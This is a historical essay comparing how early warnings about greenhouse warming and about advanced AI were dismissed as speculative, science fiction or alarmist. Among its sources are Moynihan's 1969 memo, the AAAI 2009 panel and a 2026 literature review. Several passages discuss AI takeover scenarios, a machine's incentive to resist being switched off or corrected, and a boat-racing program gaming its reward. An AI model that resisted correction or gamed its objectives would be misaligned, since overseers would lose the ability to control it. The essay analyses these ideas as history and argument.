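In October 2016, the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, from the National Science and Technology Council, mentioned fears that superintelligent machines might leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that worked on advanced AI risk, reprints the passage. The council's committee on technology judged that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy" because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not they were justified. It argued that the best way to prepare for "longer-term speculative risks" was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible while funding research on the rest.

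That is a more careful position than Ng's, but it depends on how similar the two kinds of problem are. Making current systems secure and reliable would teach engineers something about stating objectives, but much less about whether a very capable machine would resist correction. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was harsher. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he mocked the report for relaying a comparison between the promise of AI and advances in mobile computing. He thought AI should be compared with the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain, and he suspected that the officials knew better and did not want to alarm the public.

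### From "the claim outruns the data" to "it can be set aside"

Critics rarely wrote out the whole argument behind the charge. It goes something like this:

1. The warning claims more than the data show.
2. A claim that goes beyond the data has no more support than its denial.
3. Nobody needs to act on such a claim, or look into it.
4. So people can set the warning aside.

Premise 1 was true of carbon dioxide through the 1970s and of advanced AI before 2022.

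Premise 2 doesn't account for theory. Plass had no measurements of a world with twice the carbon dioxide, but he had laboratory measurements of how the gas absorbs infrared and a well-tested account of how radiation moves through air. He was extending known physics to a new case, not guessing. The AI warnings had less theory behind them. The incentive to avoid being switched off follows from quite simple reasoning, but nobody had a measured law for predicting how capable machines would actually behave. The premise is therefore closer to the truth for AI, but still overstated.

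Premise 3 depends on an unstated judgment that the warning is unlikely to be true. If a claim had exactly as much support as its denial, its chance of being true would be about even, and nobody would ignore an even chance of flooding New York. Anyone who sets the warning aside must think its chance is much lower, and must have a reason other than the missing data. Callendar's critics relied on the balance of nature, Samuel on the conviction that machines only carry out what people put into them, and Ng on a sense of how slowly AI would advance. The premise also does not distinguish between acting on a warning and investigating it. Ng declined to do either himself but did not mind if others investigated. Whether uncertainty justifies waiting to act depends on how much harm waiting could do, which is a separate argument.

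The best case for the charge is that a low starting estimate can be reasonable, because most alarming forecasts come to nothing. A person with limited time who demands more than a plausible chain of reasoning will be right far more often than wrong. Readers of the early 1950s had heard so many theories of climate that one writer complained each sounded good "until the next lad comes along". AI researchers also had a poor record. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty.

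Critics who called the warnings speculative could also quote climate scientists of the 1970s. A National Academy of Sciences panel wrote in 1975 that nobody knew how large future climatic changes would be, or where and how fast they would occur. The same year, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider reviewed published estimates of climate sensitivity and settled on 1.5 to 3 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, but added that this might prove several times too high or too low. If the scientists who took the subject most seriously thought definite statements were premature, an outsider who called the projections speculative was only repeating expert opinion.

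But "premature" is a judgement about timing, and the Academy's panel also asked for a large research programme to resolve the matter. Schneider's uncertainty ran in both directions, so it was no more reason for comfort than for alarm. By contrast, the Weather Bureau, with its "fatal blow", and Samuel, with his assurance that people would always remain in control of their machines, gave no suggestion of what might overturn their verdicts. Simon's failure also supports less than it seems to, because he was right about the event, though badly wrong about the date.

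AI researchers took a more negative view of the warnings than climate scientists had. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a panel on the field's long-term future. Its members expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Yampolskiy quotes this as an example of dismissal, which is slightly unfair because the panel also favoured more research on checking how complex systems might behave. Its members had less evidence than the climate panels. Schneider could name the feedbacks that made his estimate uncertain, and other scientists could start measuring them. An AI researcher in 2009 could run experiments on badly stated objectives, but had no machine capable enough to test whether it would resist being switched off.

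## The "science fiction" label

People who call a warning science fiction are saying that it belongs with invented stories and need not be examined as a factual claim, so they don't discuss its evidence. This differs from calling a warning speculative, which is a complaint about its evidence that better evidence can answer.

Michael Shermer doubted the AI warnings without relying on the "science fiction" label. His Scientific American article *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) quoted the roboticist Alan Winfield on what would have to happen first: people would have to build a machine equal to a human, the machine would have to understand fully how it worked, make itself far more intelligent and start consuming resources, and people would have to fail to pull the plug. Winfield called the risk improbable but not impossible. An opponent can dispute each item on that list,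 for instance by pointing out that Samuel's checkers program improved without understanding itself at all. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) said that the university planned "(believe it or not)" to study a robot takeover, "Terminator style", but gave no reason for doubt that an opponent could dispute.

People who call a warning "science fiction" may mean that the idea came from fiction, that it resembles fiction, or that people believe it because fiction moved them. Each claim needs different evidence. A critic can settle the first by checking dates and test the second by comparing the warning with a plot. The third requires knowing something about how the believers came to their view.

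### Carbon dioxide before and after the bomb

Weart writes that in the first half of the twentieth century, the few readers who came across the idea of greenhouse warming placed it in a "distant, science-fiction future" and saw it as a subject for crackpots and fantasists. His example is a 1932 Japanese children's story whose hero sets off a volcano so that its carbon dioxide will warm the Earth.

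The phrase "science fiction" is Weart's own, written long afterwards, and he does not quote anyone from the period using it to describe the theory. The scientists who rejected Callendar's work argued about sea water and absorption bands, so they treated it as a factual claim, even if they handled it badly. Weart describes something closer to indifference, among readers who thought the idea sounded like a story and gave it little more thought.

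Public attitudes then reversed in barely a decade. Weart credits more visible connections between technology and the air, with nuclear weapons central among them, rather than new scientific findings about global warming. Bomb tests threw radioactive dust into the atmosphere, and sensitive instruments detected it half a world away. This fallout was the first air pollution people recognised as global. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about pesticides, recalled that she used to think the clouds, the rain and the wind were God's. In the film *On the Beach* (1959), fallout from a nuclear war drifts around the world and kills everyone.

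The press also covered weather control at length. Experimenters tried to make rain by "seeding" clouds with silver iodide smoke. Scientists openly discussed spreading particles high in the air to interfere with sunlight, and experts speculated about firing salvoes of atomic bombs to bring rain exactly where farmers needed it. Some scientists warned of "climatological warfare". These ideas sound at least as much like science fiction as Plass's calculations do, but they came from people with laboratories and military budgets, and readers took them seriously.

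Fallout was good evidence that material released in one place could spread through the whole atmosphere in measurable amounts, which was hard to reconcile with the idea of a balance of nature. It had no bearing on whether carbon dioxide traps heat. Other things that impressed the public were not good evidence of anything. For example, from about 1953 until open-air testing ended in the mid-1960s, some people blamed nuclear tests for almost any unseasonable heat, cold, drought or flood.

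The bombs released a trivial amount of heat compared with the heat trapped by a doubling of carbon dioxide, which holds back about 4 watts per square metre. Over the Earth's surface of about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that comes to about 2 × 10¹⁵ watts. A one-megaton explosion releases about 4 × 10¹⁵ joules, so until the surface has warmed enough to restore the balance, doubled carbon dioxide adds the heat of a one-megaton bomb roughly every two seconds. At that rate, it takes about a quarter of an hour to match the heat from all the atmospheric tests ever held, which total something like 500 megatons.

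People came to believe, correctly, that human technology can change the climate of the whole planet, but they did so partly because of the wrong example. Decades later, when pollsters asked about the causes of climate change, many people still thought first of spaceship launches and nuclear explosions.

The new openness to global catastrophe helped false theories as well as true ones. By far the best-publicised climate theory of the period came from Maurice Ewing and William Donn, who proposed in 1956 that a warm spell could melt the Arctic Ocean's ice and trigger an ice age. Both were respected scientists, but later research did not support their theory. Immanuel Velikovsky and others wrote widely read books claiming that the Earth had gone through sudden cataclysms in the recent past. Weart thinks these theories deserved almost no attention as science.

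People came to associate carbon dioxide with fiction too. Revelle called the rise in the gas a huge "experiment", meaning a chance to study how the planet works, but the word increasingly reminded ordinary people of bomb tests, or of Frankenstein and his monster. By then, though, such associations probably made the warning easier to believe.

### Terminators in the newspapers

With AI, the association with science fiction mostly made the warnings harder to take seriously. In November 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, announced a Cambridge centre for the study of threats to human survival. Price accepted that people tended to regard the worry about machines as "a flakey concern". The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* lists climate change among the centre's subjects, along with biotechnology,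 artificial life and nanotechnology, but its headline and picture are about robots. The picture shows a Terminator, the killer robot from the 1984 film, and the caption explains that in the film the machines start to turn on the humans.

Other outlets did much the same. *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, collects the headlines, including "'Terminator centre' to open at Cambridge University" and another that said robots were more likely than cancer to kill readers. The "silliness heuristic" is the habit of ruling out a claim because it sounds silly. The headlines exaggerate the danger, and hardly any deny it. The exaggerated version is easier to laugh at than what the Cambridge group had proposed.

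Journalists had a commercial reason to mention robots or AI in headlines. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that doing so guaranteed twice as many clicks (*AI in the UK*, 2018). In 2015, O'Connor reported on Twitter that a robot had killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany. The post spread widely because her name is almost the same as that of Sarah Connor, the heroine of *The Terminator*, and many of the replies were jokes about the film.

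Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research laboratory, complained in a 2017 interview that press articles about AI had always carried the same picture, though he had seen less of it lately. The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* quotes him as saying, "It was always Terminator, 100 percent." His figure was not based on a count, but the Cambridge coverage suggests he was not far wrong.

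### How scientists and officials used the label

Those who warned about AI expected the "science fiction" label. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek (2014) began *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* with a film then in cinemas about a scientist who becomes a superintelligent machine. They wrote that it was tempting to dismiss such machines as "mere science fiction", and that doing so could be the worst mistake in history. They then gave their reasons for thinking such machines possible.

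However, they reminded readers of the film by including the word that Depp's character uses for Good's intelligence explosion. To show how little anyone was preparing, they also imagined an alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades, which was an odd example for an article trying to separate AI from science fiction.

The Rehearsal Studio (2014), a personal blog, responded within days. The blogger wrote that if something other than the film had inspired Hawking, "I might treat this article with more respect." The film lowered the blogger's opinion of the article even though the blogger agreed with its "punch line".

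Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, gave his 2015 talk *Intelligence Explosion* the subtitle "Science or Fiction?" He never returned to those words in his slides. He discussed how quickly machines were learning to see and hear, which was one of his reasons for taking the subject more seriously.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used the "science fiction" label in 2019 as a conclusion. She wrote that without more insight into the nature of intelligence, speculation about superintelligent machines "will remain in the realm of science fiction" and cannot be a basis for policy. Her use of the label amounts to a charge of speculation, since she names what would change her mind.

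Witnesses to the House of Lords committee used the label mainly to explain public opinion. Many AI researchers told it that people had an unduly negative view of AI, created largely by Hollywood and sensational reporting, and that this view drew attention to remote threats such as superintelligence and away from immediate problems. The committee agreed that popular images of AI were "light-years away" from a more mundane reality. In *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, held that November, Lord Suri (2018) repeated the complaint, blaming films from *The Terminator* to the *Avengers* series for presenting AI as out of control.

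The witnesses' explanation has some weaknesses. Some of them feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, so they had an interest in keeping the public calm. Other witnesses blamed researchers, who they said had exaggerated what AI could do in order to win grants. The Royal Society's own study also suggests that participants' opinions did not come from films like *The Terminator*. The Society told the committee that they had taken "a broadly pragmatic approach" to machine learning, asking who was using it, who would benefit and what would happen if it made mistakes.

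LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the best-known published use of the label in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), where they wrote that AI takeover had "long been the stuff of science fiction". They described HAL, the spaceship computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the defence system that starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They then argued on the merits that intelligence is a means of pursuing goals and does not supply them. Animals try to survive and dominate because natural selection gave them those drives, and machines have never been through natural selection. Even among animals, intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy.

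This is a good answer to Skynet, but it does not address the argument about keeping control, which does not depend on a survival instinct. LeCun and Zador also wrote that machine intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it", but Wiener's worry was that people would set the wrong goal. As reassurance, they cited Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being. Asimov invented the law for his stories, many of which are about his laws going wrong.

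Steven Pinker also used a mocking label, but he gave an argument with it. *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) published in Popular Science, calls the feared event "the Robopocalypse" and argues that the fear depends on a "muzzy conception of intelligence", which treats intelligence as a potion that grants wishes.

Sceptics who published usually gave reasons as well, but they may not have done so in conversation. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), David Krueger recalled that before he entered machine learning, he assumed researchers had good reasons for not worrying. After ten years in the field, he thought the reasons were mainly cultural and historical. He wrote that when outsiders raised the concern, researchers had been too quick to call them ignorant and dismiss their worries as science fiction, and that in his experience the researchers often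 did not know the arguments. Krueger thinks the danger is real, so he is not neutral, and he gives no numbers. But people seldom write down casual dismissals, so recollections like his may be the best evidence available.

### Where an idea comes from and whether it is true

Rejecting a claim because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. In 1932, the physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which features atomic bombs. The following year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process that makes such bombs possible. He later acknowledged Wells's influence, but whether a chain reaction would work depended on how many neutrons a splitting atom gives off, which physicists measured.

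The claim that warnings about AI came from science fiction is only partly right. Butler and Karel Čapek both imagined machines taking over before there were computers, and Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". But Wiener based his reasoning on an existing checkers program, and Good published his paper on the intelligence explosion in 1965, three years before HAL appeared in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Stanley Kubrick consulted Good while making the film.

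A warning's resemblance to science fiction does not show that it is wrong. In Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), a robot sent to fetch selenium keeps circling the pool because a weakly worded order exactly balances its rule about protecting itself. OpenAI's real boat-racing program also went round in circles, though the cause was a badly chosen reward rather than a conflict between rules.

The genetic-fallacy objection has limits, though. Most of what science fiction depicts never happens, and people remember Szilard because he was an exception. Someone who knows only that an idea comes from a novel can reasonably consider it unlikely, at least until there is an argument to examine.

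Fiction also matters when the evidence for a claim is that many people believe it. If ten thousand people fear AI because they saw the same film, their number is almost no evidence that AI is dangerous, since they would fear it either way. This weakens any argument based on how many clever people are worried. It does not weaken Wiener's bottle factory example, which does not depend on how many people believe it.

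Experimental evidence also suggests that a good story can make an event seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same break would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone. The invasion made the break easier to picture. Many AI scenarios have the same effect, because each added detail helps the reader imagine the outcome while making the whole sequence less likely to happen as described.

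### What the critics get right

Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, makes the most sustained case that science fiction influences people who believe the warnings about AI. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) argues that writers such as Arthur C. Clarke, Isaac Asimov and William Gibson have supplied several generations of scientists and engineers with ideas, and notes that some universities have used science fiction to teach AI. Grba accepts that scientific work also influences the genre, but he worries that popular stories can give certain ideas undeserved credibility and crowd out the alternatives. A sudden takeover by a single machine, for example, is much easier to dramatise than a slow loss of control to many ordinary ones.

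Grba also repeats a useful test, which is whether a reader could replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" without changing the meaning. He says this is possible in many accounts. The substitution would ruin Wiener's account of the checkers program, which depends on how the weights change after each game. But one of the founding texts, Good's account of what happens after the first ultraintelligent machine, has a real weakness by this test. The substitution does much less damage there because Good says almost nothing about how such a machine would work.

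Grba's objection to Bostrom is less convincing. He argues that software built for a fixed goal would have no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but in Bostrom's argument control is a means to whatever goal the software already has. Grba is more generous to Russell's *Human Compatible*. He finds it plausible that engineers might irreversibly hand critical tasks to powerful systems without strong enough controls, which concedes much of what worried Russell. The essay also describes science fiction's influence on researchers without measuring it. Comparing researchers who grew up with the genre to those who did not would be a first step.

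In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) systematically reviewed the academic literature on AI and existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity. In September 2024 they searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 items. They removed 45 duplicates, then cut the remaining 188 to 110 after reading the abstracts. Another 29 did not meet their criteria, which left 81 papers. At least two of the three authors read each paper, using a shared coding sheet.

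The reviewers report that a considerable share of the papers tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, usually without evidence that machines could have such states. One author expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". Many papers calculated probabilities or dates for events that nobody knows how to model. Almost none discussed the chips, money and institutions that any such machine would need. The reviewers conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible outcomes that policymakers should prioritize. Wishful worries are problems that it would be nice to have instead of the present ones.

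If the review describes the papers correctly, the label fits part of this literature fairly well. A machine that becomes conscious, learns that it can die and turns on its makers closely resembles HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But neither Wiener nor Russell relied on machine consciousness, and a paper that does makes a different and weaker claim. The review therefore counts heavily against those papers and much less against the core argument.

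The sample also has gaps, some of which Bareis and colleagues point out. Their search excluded blogs, books and commentaries, which they note dominate this debate, so they did not assess Bostrom's and Russell's books. They add that critics of the idea also seem to publish outside the two databases. The search terms included "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", so the search would have missed an engineer's paper on specification gaming that avoided such language. They also write "many" and "a considerable proportion" instead of giving counts.

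### Why the label stuck to AI

The review, published in 2026, sixty-six years after Wiener's paper, opens with the remark that hostile takeover and apocalyptic destruction may sound like the plot of a science-fiction blockbuster. Carbon dioxide, by comparison, had moved out of the "science-fiction future" in about a decade.

Part of the explanation is that carbon dioxide could be measured. Anyone who suspected in 1965 that the warning was a fantasy could look at Keeling's readings of the gas in the atmosphere. Before 2022, AI had no equivalent measurement and no public demonstration comparable to nuclear fallout. The closest thing to a demonstration was a video game in which an AI-controlled boat repeatedly caught fire while circling to collect points instead of finishing the race.

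The AI warning was also easier to turn into a story. Carbon dioxide has no aims, so a film about it needs a villain from somewhere else. The AI warning is about a system that pursues a goal against the interests of the people around it, as a villain does. This suited screenwriters, and their films gave picture editors images such as the Terminator to use in news coverage. People who warned about AI could hardly avoid the resemblance to fiction, because an accurate summary of their argument sounds like a film plot.

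Krueger's explanation is that by 2012 AI had been through several cycles of hype that came to nothing, and most people in the field had narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks such as driving. He writes that they had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in reproducing human intelligence. *AI in the UK* supports his account of these cycles. In the 1960s, some researchers promised to solve machine intelligence within a generation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, who led a British government inquiry, doubted that anyone would build a general-purpose AI in the twentieth century, if at all. Enthusiasm collapsed again at the end of the 1980s.

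Researchers who had lived through this had good reason to avoid anyone who promised or warned of superintelligence, even if they had formed no view on whether the threat was real. Some even avoided calling their field "artificial intelligence". The Lords committee noted that many computer scientists preferred "machine learning", partly because it was less likely to mislead the public.

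## The charge of alarmism and the appeal of the middle position

A critic who calls a warning alarmist is accusing the person who gave it of exaggerating, out of temperament or self-interest. The critic can do this without any view on how much infrared radiation carbon dioxide absorbs, or on whether a machine would gain by resisting correction. Excitable and calm people alike can be right or wrong about the physics.

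The charge can still matter, because most people who hear a warning can't check it and have to decide how far to trust the person giving it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real. A careful scientist would warn of it nine times in ten if it were real and one time in ten if it were not, so that scientist's warning raises the chance to 50 per cent. An alarmist would also warn nine times in ten if it were real, but eight times in ten if it were not, so an alarmist's warning raises the chance only to 11 per cent. A listener who learns that the speaker is an alarmist therefore has reason to return to about 10 per cent, but not to go lower.

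A record of exaggeration is the best evidence for a charge of alarmism, because it shows how often someone's warnings were unfounded. In the 1970s the American climatologist Reid Bryson told the public that smoke and dust were cooling the planet dangerously. J. S. Sawyer of the UK Meteorological Office called him misleading and alarmist in a letter of June 1976, according to All Our Yesterdays, a website on the history of climate politics. Bryson's forecast turned out wrong, but some of the exaggeration came from other people. Weart reports that Bryson used his preface to a popular book on the coming cold to warn readers that the book was neither accurate nor balanced.

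An interest in the outcome is weaker evidence of alarmism, because nearly everybody has one. Climate scientists who called for more research were also asking for more money. In correspondence about energy policy in April 1980, the British Cabinet Secretary, Robert Armstrong, told John Ashworth, chief scientist in the Cabinet Office, that frightening the public with global warming so that it would accept nuclear power "would need much thought" (quoted in All Our Yesterdays). The letter would have given anyone who saw it good reason to be wary of official warnings, but it had no bearing on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet.

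People have reason to doubt a judgement that requires expertise the speaker lacks. They have less reason to doubt the speaker's report of what experts found, because they can check it against the experts' work.

### The White House exchange of 1969 and 1970

Daniel Patrick Moynihan (1969), a sociologist who advised President Richard Nixon on urban affairs, explained the carbon dioxide problem to another adviser, John Ehrlichman, in a memo dated 17 September. He admitted that nobody had very satisfactory measurements. But he thought the problem was real, and that it could "seize the imagination of persons normally indifferent to projects of apocalyptic change". It was "pretty clearly agreed", he wrote, that carbon dioxide would rise 25 per cent by 2000. This could warm the air near the ground by 7 °F, or about 4 °C, and raise the sea by 10 feet. "Goodbye New York," he added. "Goodbye Washington,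 for that matter. We have no data on Seattle." (Ehrlichman had practised law in Seattle.)

Moynihan then allowed that dust might offset the warming, or that people might make "mammoth" efforts to counter it, such as giving up fossil fuels. He wanted the administration to get involved, perhaps through NATO, and to start with a worldwide monitoring system. He believed that only the United States was doing any serious monitoring, with one or two stations.

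He attached the conclusions of the 1965 report by the President's Science Advisory Committee. The full report shows where he exaggerated.

| | Moynihan, 1969 | President's Science Advisory Committee, 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide by 2000 | Up 25 per cent | Up 25 per cent since the nineteenth century |
| Warming that could follow | 7 °F | 1.1 to 7 °F, probably an overestimate |
| Rise in sea level | 10 feet | 400 feet if all Antarctic ice melted; 4 feet a decade if that took 1,000 years |

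Moynihan took the top of the temperature range and left out the rest. His figure of 10 feet for the rise in sea level is harder to trace. To illustrate the effect on the sea, Revelle's group had supposed that the Antarctic ice would take 1,000 years to melt. At that rate the sea would rise 10 feet in 25 years, so he may have applied the rate to roughly the years left in the century. But the illustration assumed that the ice was already melting steadily. Between 1969 and 2000 the sea rose by two or three inches.

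The attachment sent to Ehrlichman contained neither figure. In its conclusions, Revelle's group gave no figure for temperature or sea level and wrote that it was "impossible" at present to predict the effects quantitatively.

Moynihan's forecast for carbon dioxide was too cautious. The gas passed 350 parts per million, a quarter above its pre-industrial level, in 1988, according to Bunk's *This Whole Thing Really Snuck Up On Us* (2025). At a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, that increase eventually brings just under 1 °C of warming, about a quarter of Moynihan's figure. The charge of alarmism is fair for his warming figure but not for his proposal to take more measurements.

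Hubert Heffner (1970), deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology, replied on 26 January that the more he looked into the matter, the more he found "two classes of doom-sayers", with "the silent majority in between". One class thought dust in the air would turn people into "snow-tripping mastodons", and the other thought people would have to "grow gills" to survive the rising sea. Nixon had made the phrase "silent majority" famous in a speech two months earlier.

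After the joke, Heffner wrote that he thought it important to find out the true situation because the possible consequences were so large. He was asking Robert White, head of the agency that ran the Weather Bureau, to give the problem some attention, and he planned to raise it in a speech to a large engineering society. He called the people giving warnings doom-sayers but still wanted to know whether they were right. He and Moynihan agreed on the next step. His weakness was that he treated the two classes as equals without giving any evidence for either.

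AP's *Moynihan, as Nixon aide, warned of global warming* (2010) publicized the exchange when the Nixon library released it. White House aides had continued to discuss the subject. In July 1970 another aide, John Whitaker, read a paper on human influence on climate and called the problem "particularly hairy", according to *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970*. In December 1971 Heffner's office proposed sixteen monitoring stations, costing up to $23 million a year. Its staff declined to calculate the benefits because these included "ensuring man's survival". The government never carried out the plan, as Inside Climate News' *Nixon Advisers' Climate Research Plan* recounts, though it opened new carbon dioxide stations in Alaska and American Samoa in 1973.

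### Prophets of doom

Some climate scientists also made the charge of alarmism. William Kellogg, a respected climatologist, complained in 1971 that "prophets of doom" had taken the public's attention and that virtually none of them were scientists. He called the planet's life-support system "remarkably stable" and pointed out that natural sources of contamination far outweighed human ones. This comparison is misleading for carbon dioxide, because natural sources and human ones affect the amount in the air differently. Plants, soils and the sea release much more of the gas than people do, but they also absorb about as much as they release, while roughly half of what people add stays in the air.

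Kellogg was uneasy too. Weart quotes him confessing to a "haunting realization" that people might be able to change the Earth's climate. Kellogg seems to have objected mainly to the tone and credentials of people whose conclusion he half shared.

John Mason, director-general of the UK Meteorological Office, used the same phrase in a 1976 lecture. He said there was "no need for panic induced by the prophets of doom", because the climate system was robust and contained negative feedbacks, which counteract changes. He thought people had a long way to go before they could seriously disrupt it. Mason was speaking mainly about ozone and airborne particles, and he conceded that greenhouse warming might become significant in 50 to 100 years. Many of the scientists who were worried would have accepted something close to that timetable. There was also probably no panic to calm. Weart finds no sign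 of one, or even of much public anxiety, although he notes that nobody took a poll.

Mason's office gave ministers' advisers the same reassurance. In May 1976, after two unusually mild years, the chair of a Whitehall committee on world trends asked whether the previous year's advice that there was no known cause for concern still stood. Sawyer replied that it was "still valid", according to All Our Yesterdays' *May 20, 1976* (2024).

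By 1980 British officials had a report of their own on climatic change, and Ashworth took it to the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. Much later he told the Daily Gazette, a local newspaper in Essex, that she had asked him, "are you seriously telling me my Government should be worrying about the weather?" He recalled that climate change was then "one of the nuttier notions" and that he had to talk fast to keep his job.

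The exact words are uncertain. In the newspaper's opening sentence, Thatcher tells Ashworth he is mad, but in his own account "people" thought so and she only asked a question. In the shorter version in John Campbell's 2003 biography of Thatcher, she asks whether she should worry about the weather. The date is partly inferred. Ingenious Pursuits' *Monckton, Margaret and a bit of truth* (2013), a blog post by someone who knew the Ashworth family, notes that Ashworth left his job in the summer of 1981, so the conversation must have taken place in Thatcher's first two years in office. The versions agree that Thatcher, a chemist by training, heard a claim about climate as a claim about weather, eight years before she took up the subject herself.

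### From civil defence to climate policy

Officials who rejected alarm usually also rejected complacency. In *Between complacency and panic*, Gabriel Henderson (2020) traces this pairing to American civil defence in the 1950s, when the Eisenhower administration wanted citizens to prepare for nuclear attack. Its officials concluded from psychological research that hysterical people would not act sensibly during an attack and that complacent people would not be watchful enough before one. Dwight Chapman, a psychologist at Vassar College, wrote in 1953 that authorities could protect the public only if people were "neither too paralyzed nor too frenzied" to do what was necessary.

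Scientists adopted the formula. In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar, who wanted to measure how much radioactive strontium from bomb tests was reaching people, urged experts to publish the results without encouraging "complacency or fear". Revelle wrote similarly about radioactive waste in the sea.

In the early 1970s leading scientists, worried that the public was losing trust in them, applied the same language to the environment. In 1973 Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, and the physicist Alexander Zucker published "Between complacency and panic", in which they looked for approaches that would suit both industry and environmentalists. That February Nixon told Congress that there was always "a sensible middle ground between the Cassandras and the Pollyannas". Pollyanna is the heroine of a 1913 novel who finds something to be glad about in everything. Cassandra,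 in Greek myth, correctly foretells the fall of Troy but nobody believes her, so her name is a poor one for people who exaggerate.

Revelle also chaired the Academy's 1977 panel on energy and climate, which hoped its report would "lead neither to panic nor to complacency". Academy officials compared the situation to a yellow traffic light. Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, used almost the same words in a memo that month. Two years later the climatologist Helmut Landsberg wrote that being alert was wise but "being alarmist is foolish".

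The wording had barely changed since the 1950s, but people now applied it differently. In civil defence it described a state of mind, and moderate fear made sense there because someone worried enough to build a shelter and calm enough to use it is more likely to survive. In climate policy, people came to use it for how much action to take, which in practice meant doing research now and deciding later. Moderate fear may well help people think clearly, but that doesn't mean the response should be moderate. Henderson calls Press's phrase a way to buy time, and reports that a vocal minority thought the moderate course failed future generations.

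People who wanted to be moderate did not agree on what that required. Weart describes a 1972 symposium at which one expert called himself "rather conservative" and said he would want better data before he said anything political about carbon dioxide. A colleague replied that doing nothing while the situation was changing very rapidly was "not a conservative thing to do".

### Splitting the difference

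People are drawn to a middle option even when it is in the middle only because of the other options offered. In an experiment published in 1992, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered one group a choice between cameras costing about $170 and $240, and the group split evenly. When another group could also choose a $470 camera, 57 per cent chose the $240 one.

There is also a respectable argument for the middle. Suppose two people estimate a quantity as *a* and *b*, and its true value is *t*. The midpoint *m* then satisfies

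|m − t| ≤ ½ (|a − t| + |b − t|).

The error of the midpoint between two people's estimates is never larger than the average of their errors. A listener with no idea whom to believe therefore does at least as well, on average, by choosing the midpoint as by picking one person at random, and does better if the truth lies between the two estimates. If one of Heffner's doom-sayers expected the world of 2000 to be 4 °C colder and the other 4 °C warmer, the midpoint was no change, which was closer to what happened than either forecast.

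But Heffner didn't need to pick at random, because he could compare the evidence for each forecast. Dust and carbon dioxide are also separate causes, so their effects add together. If dust cools the world by 1 °C and carbon dioxide warms it by 3 °C, the result is 2 °C of warming, while the midpoint of the two forecasts is only 1 °C. Rain washes most dust out of the lower air within weeks, but much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so its warming increasingly outweighs the cooling from dust as long as people keep burning fuel. "No change" was a tolerable guess for 2000, but it becomes less accurate with every decade after that.

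The midpoint also depends on which views count as extreme. If Heffner had left out the people who feared an ice age, his silent majority would have stood at 2 °C of warming, halfway between no change and 4 °C, even though the atmosphere would have been the same.

### The panel of AI researchers

The panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up in 2008 also placed itself between two extremes. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported that the panel was sceptical of popular expectations of utopia, which they associated with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and of catastrophe, which they associated with novels and films about robots out of control.

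AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the panel's 25 members. They included Andrew Ng, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Peter Stone, who later led the Stanford report of 2016. Bostrom, who had been writing about superintelligence since 1998, was not a member. In February 2009 nineteen members met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of moving genes between organisms. The chairs chose the site partly because of that earlier meeting, but wrote that the two situations were very different. The biologists had met during a moratorium on fast-moving experiments, while AI researchers were open about finding their field's progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

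The subgroup that considered loss of control suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Some panelists also wanted research to define an intelligence explosion better, which the chairs thought would improve understanding of how likely one was. If the likelihood still needed research, it was early to assure the public that it was low. The chairs gave no estimate of it, and the closest they came to giving a reason in their report was to mention the slow progress.

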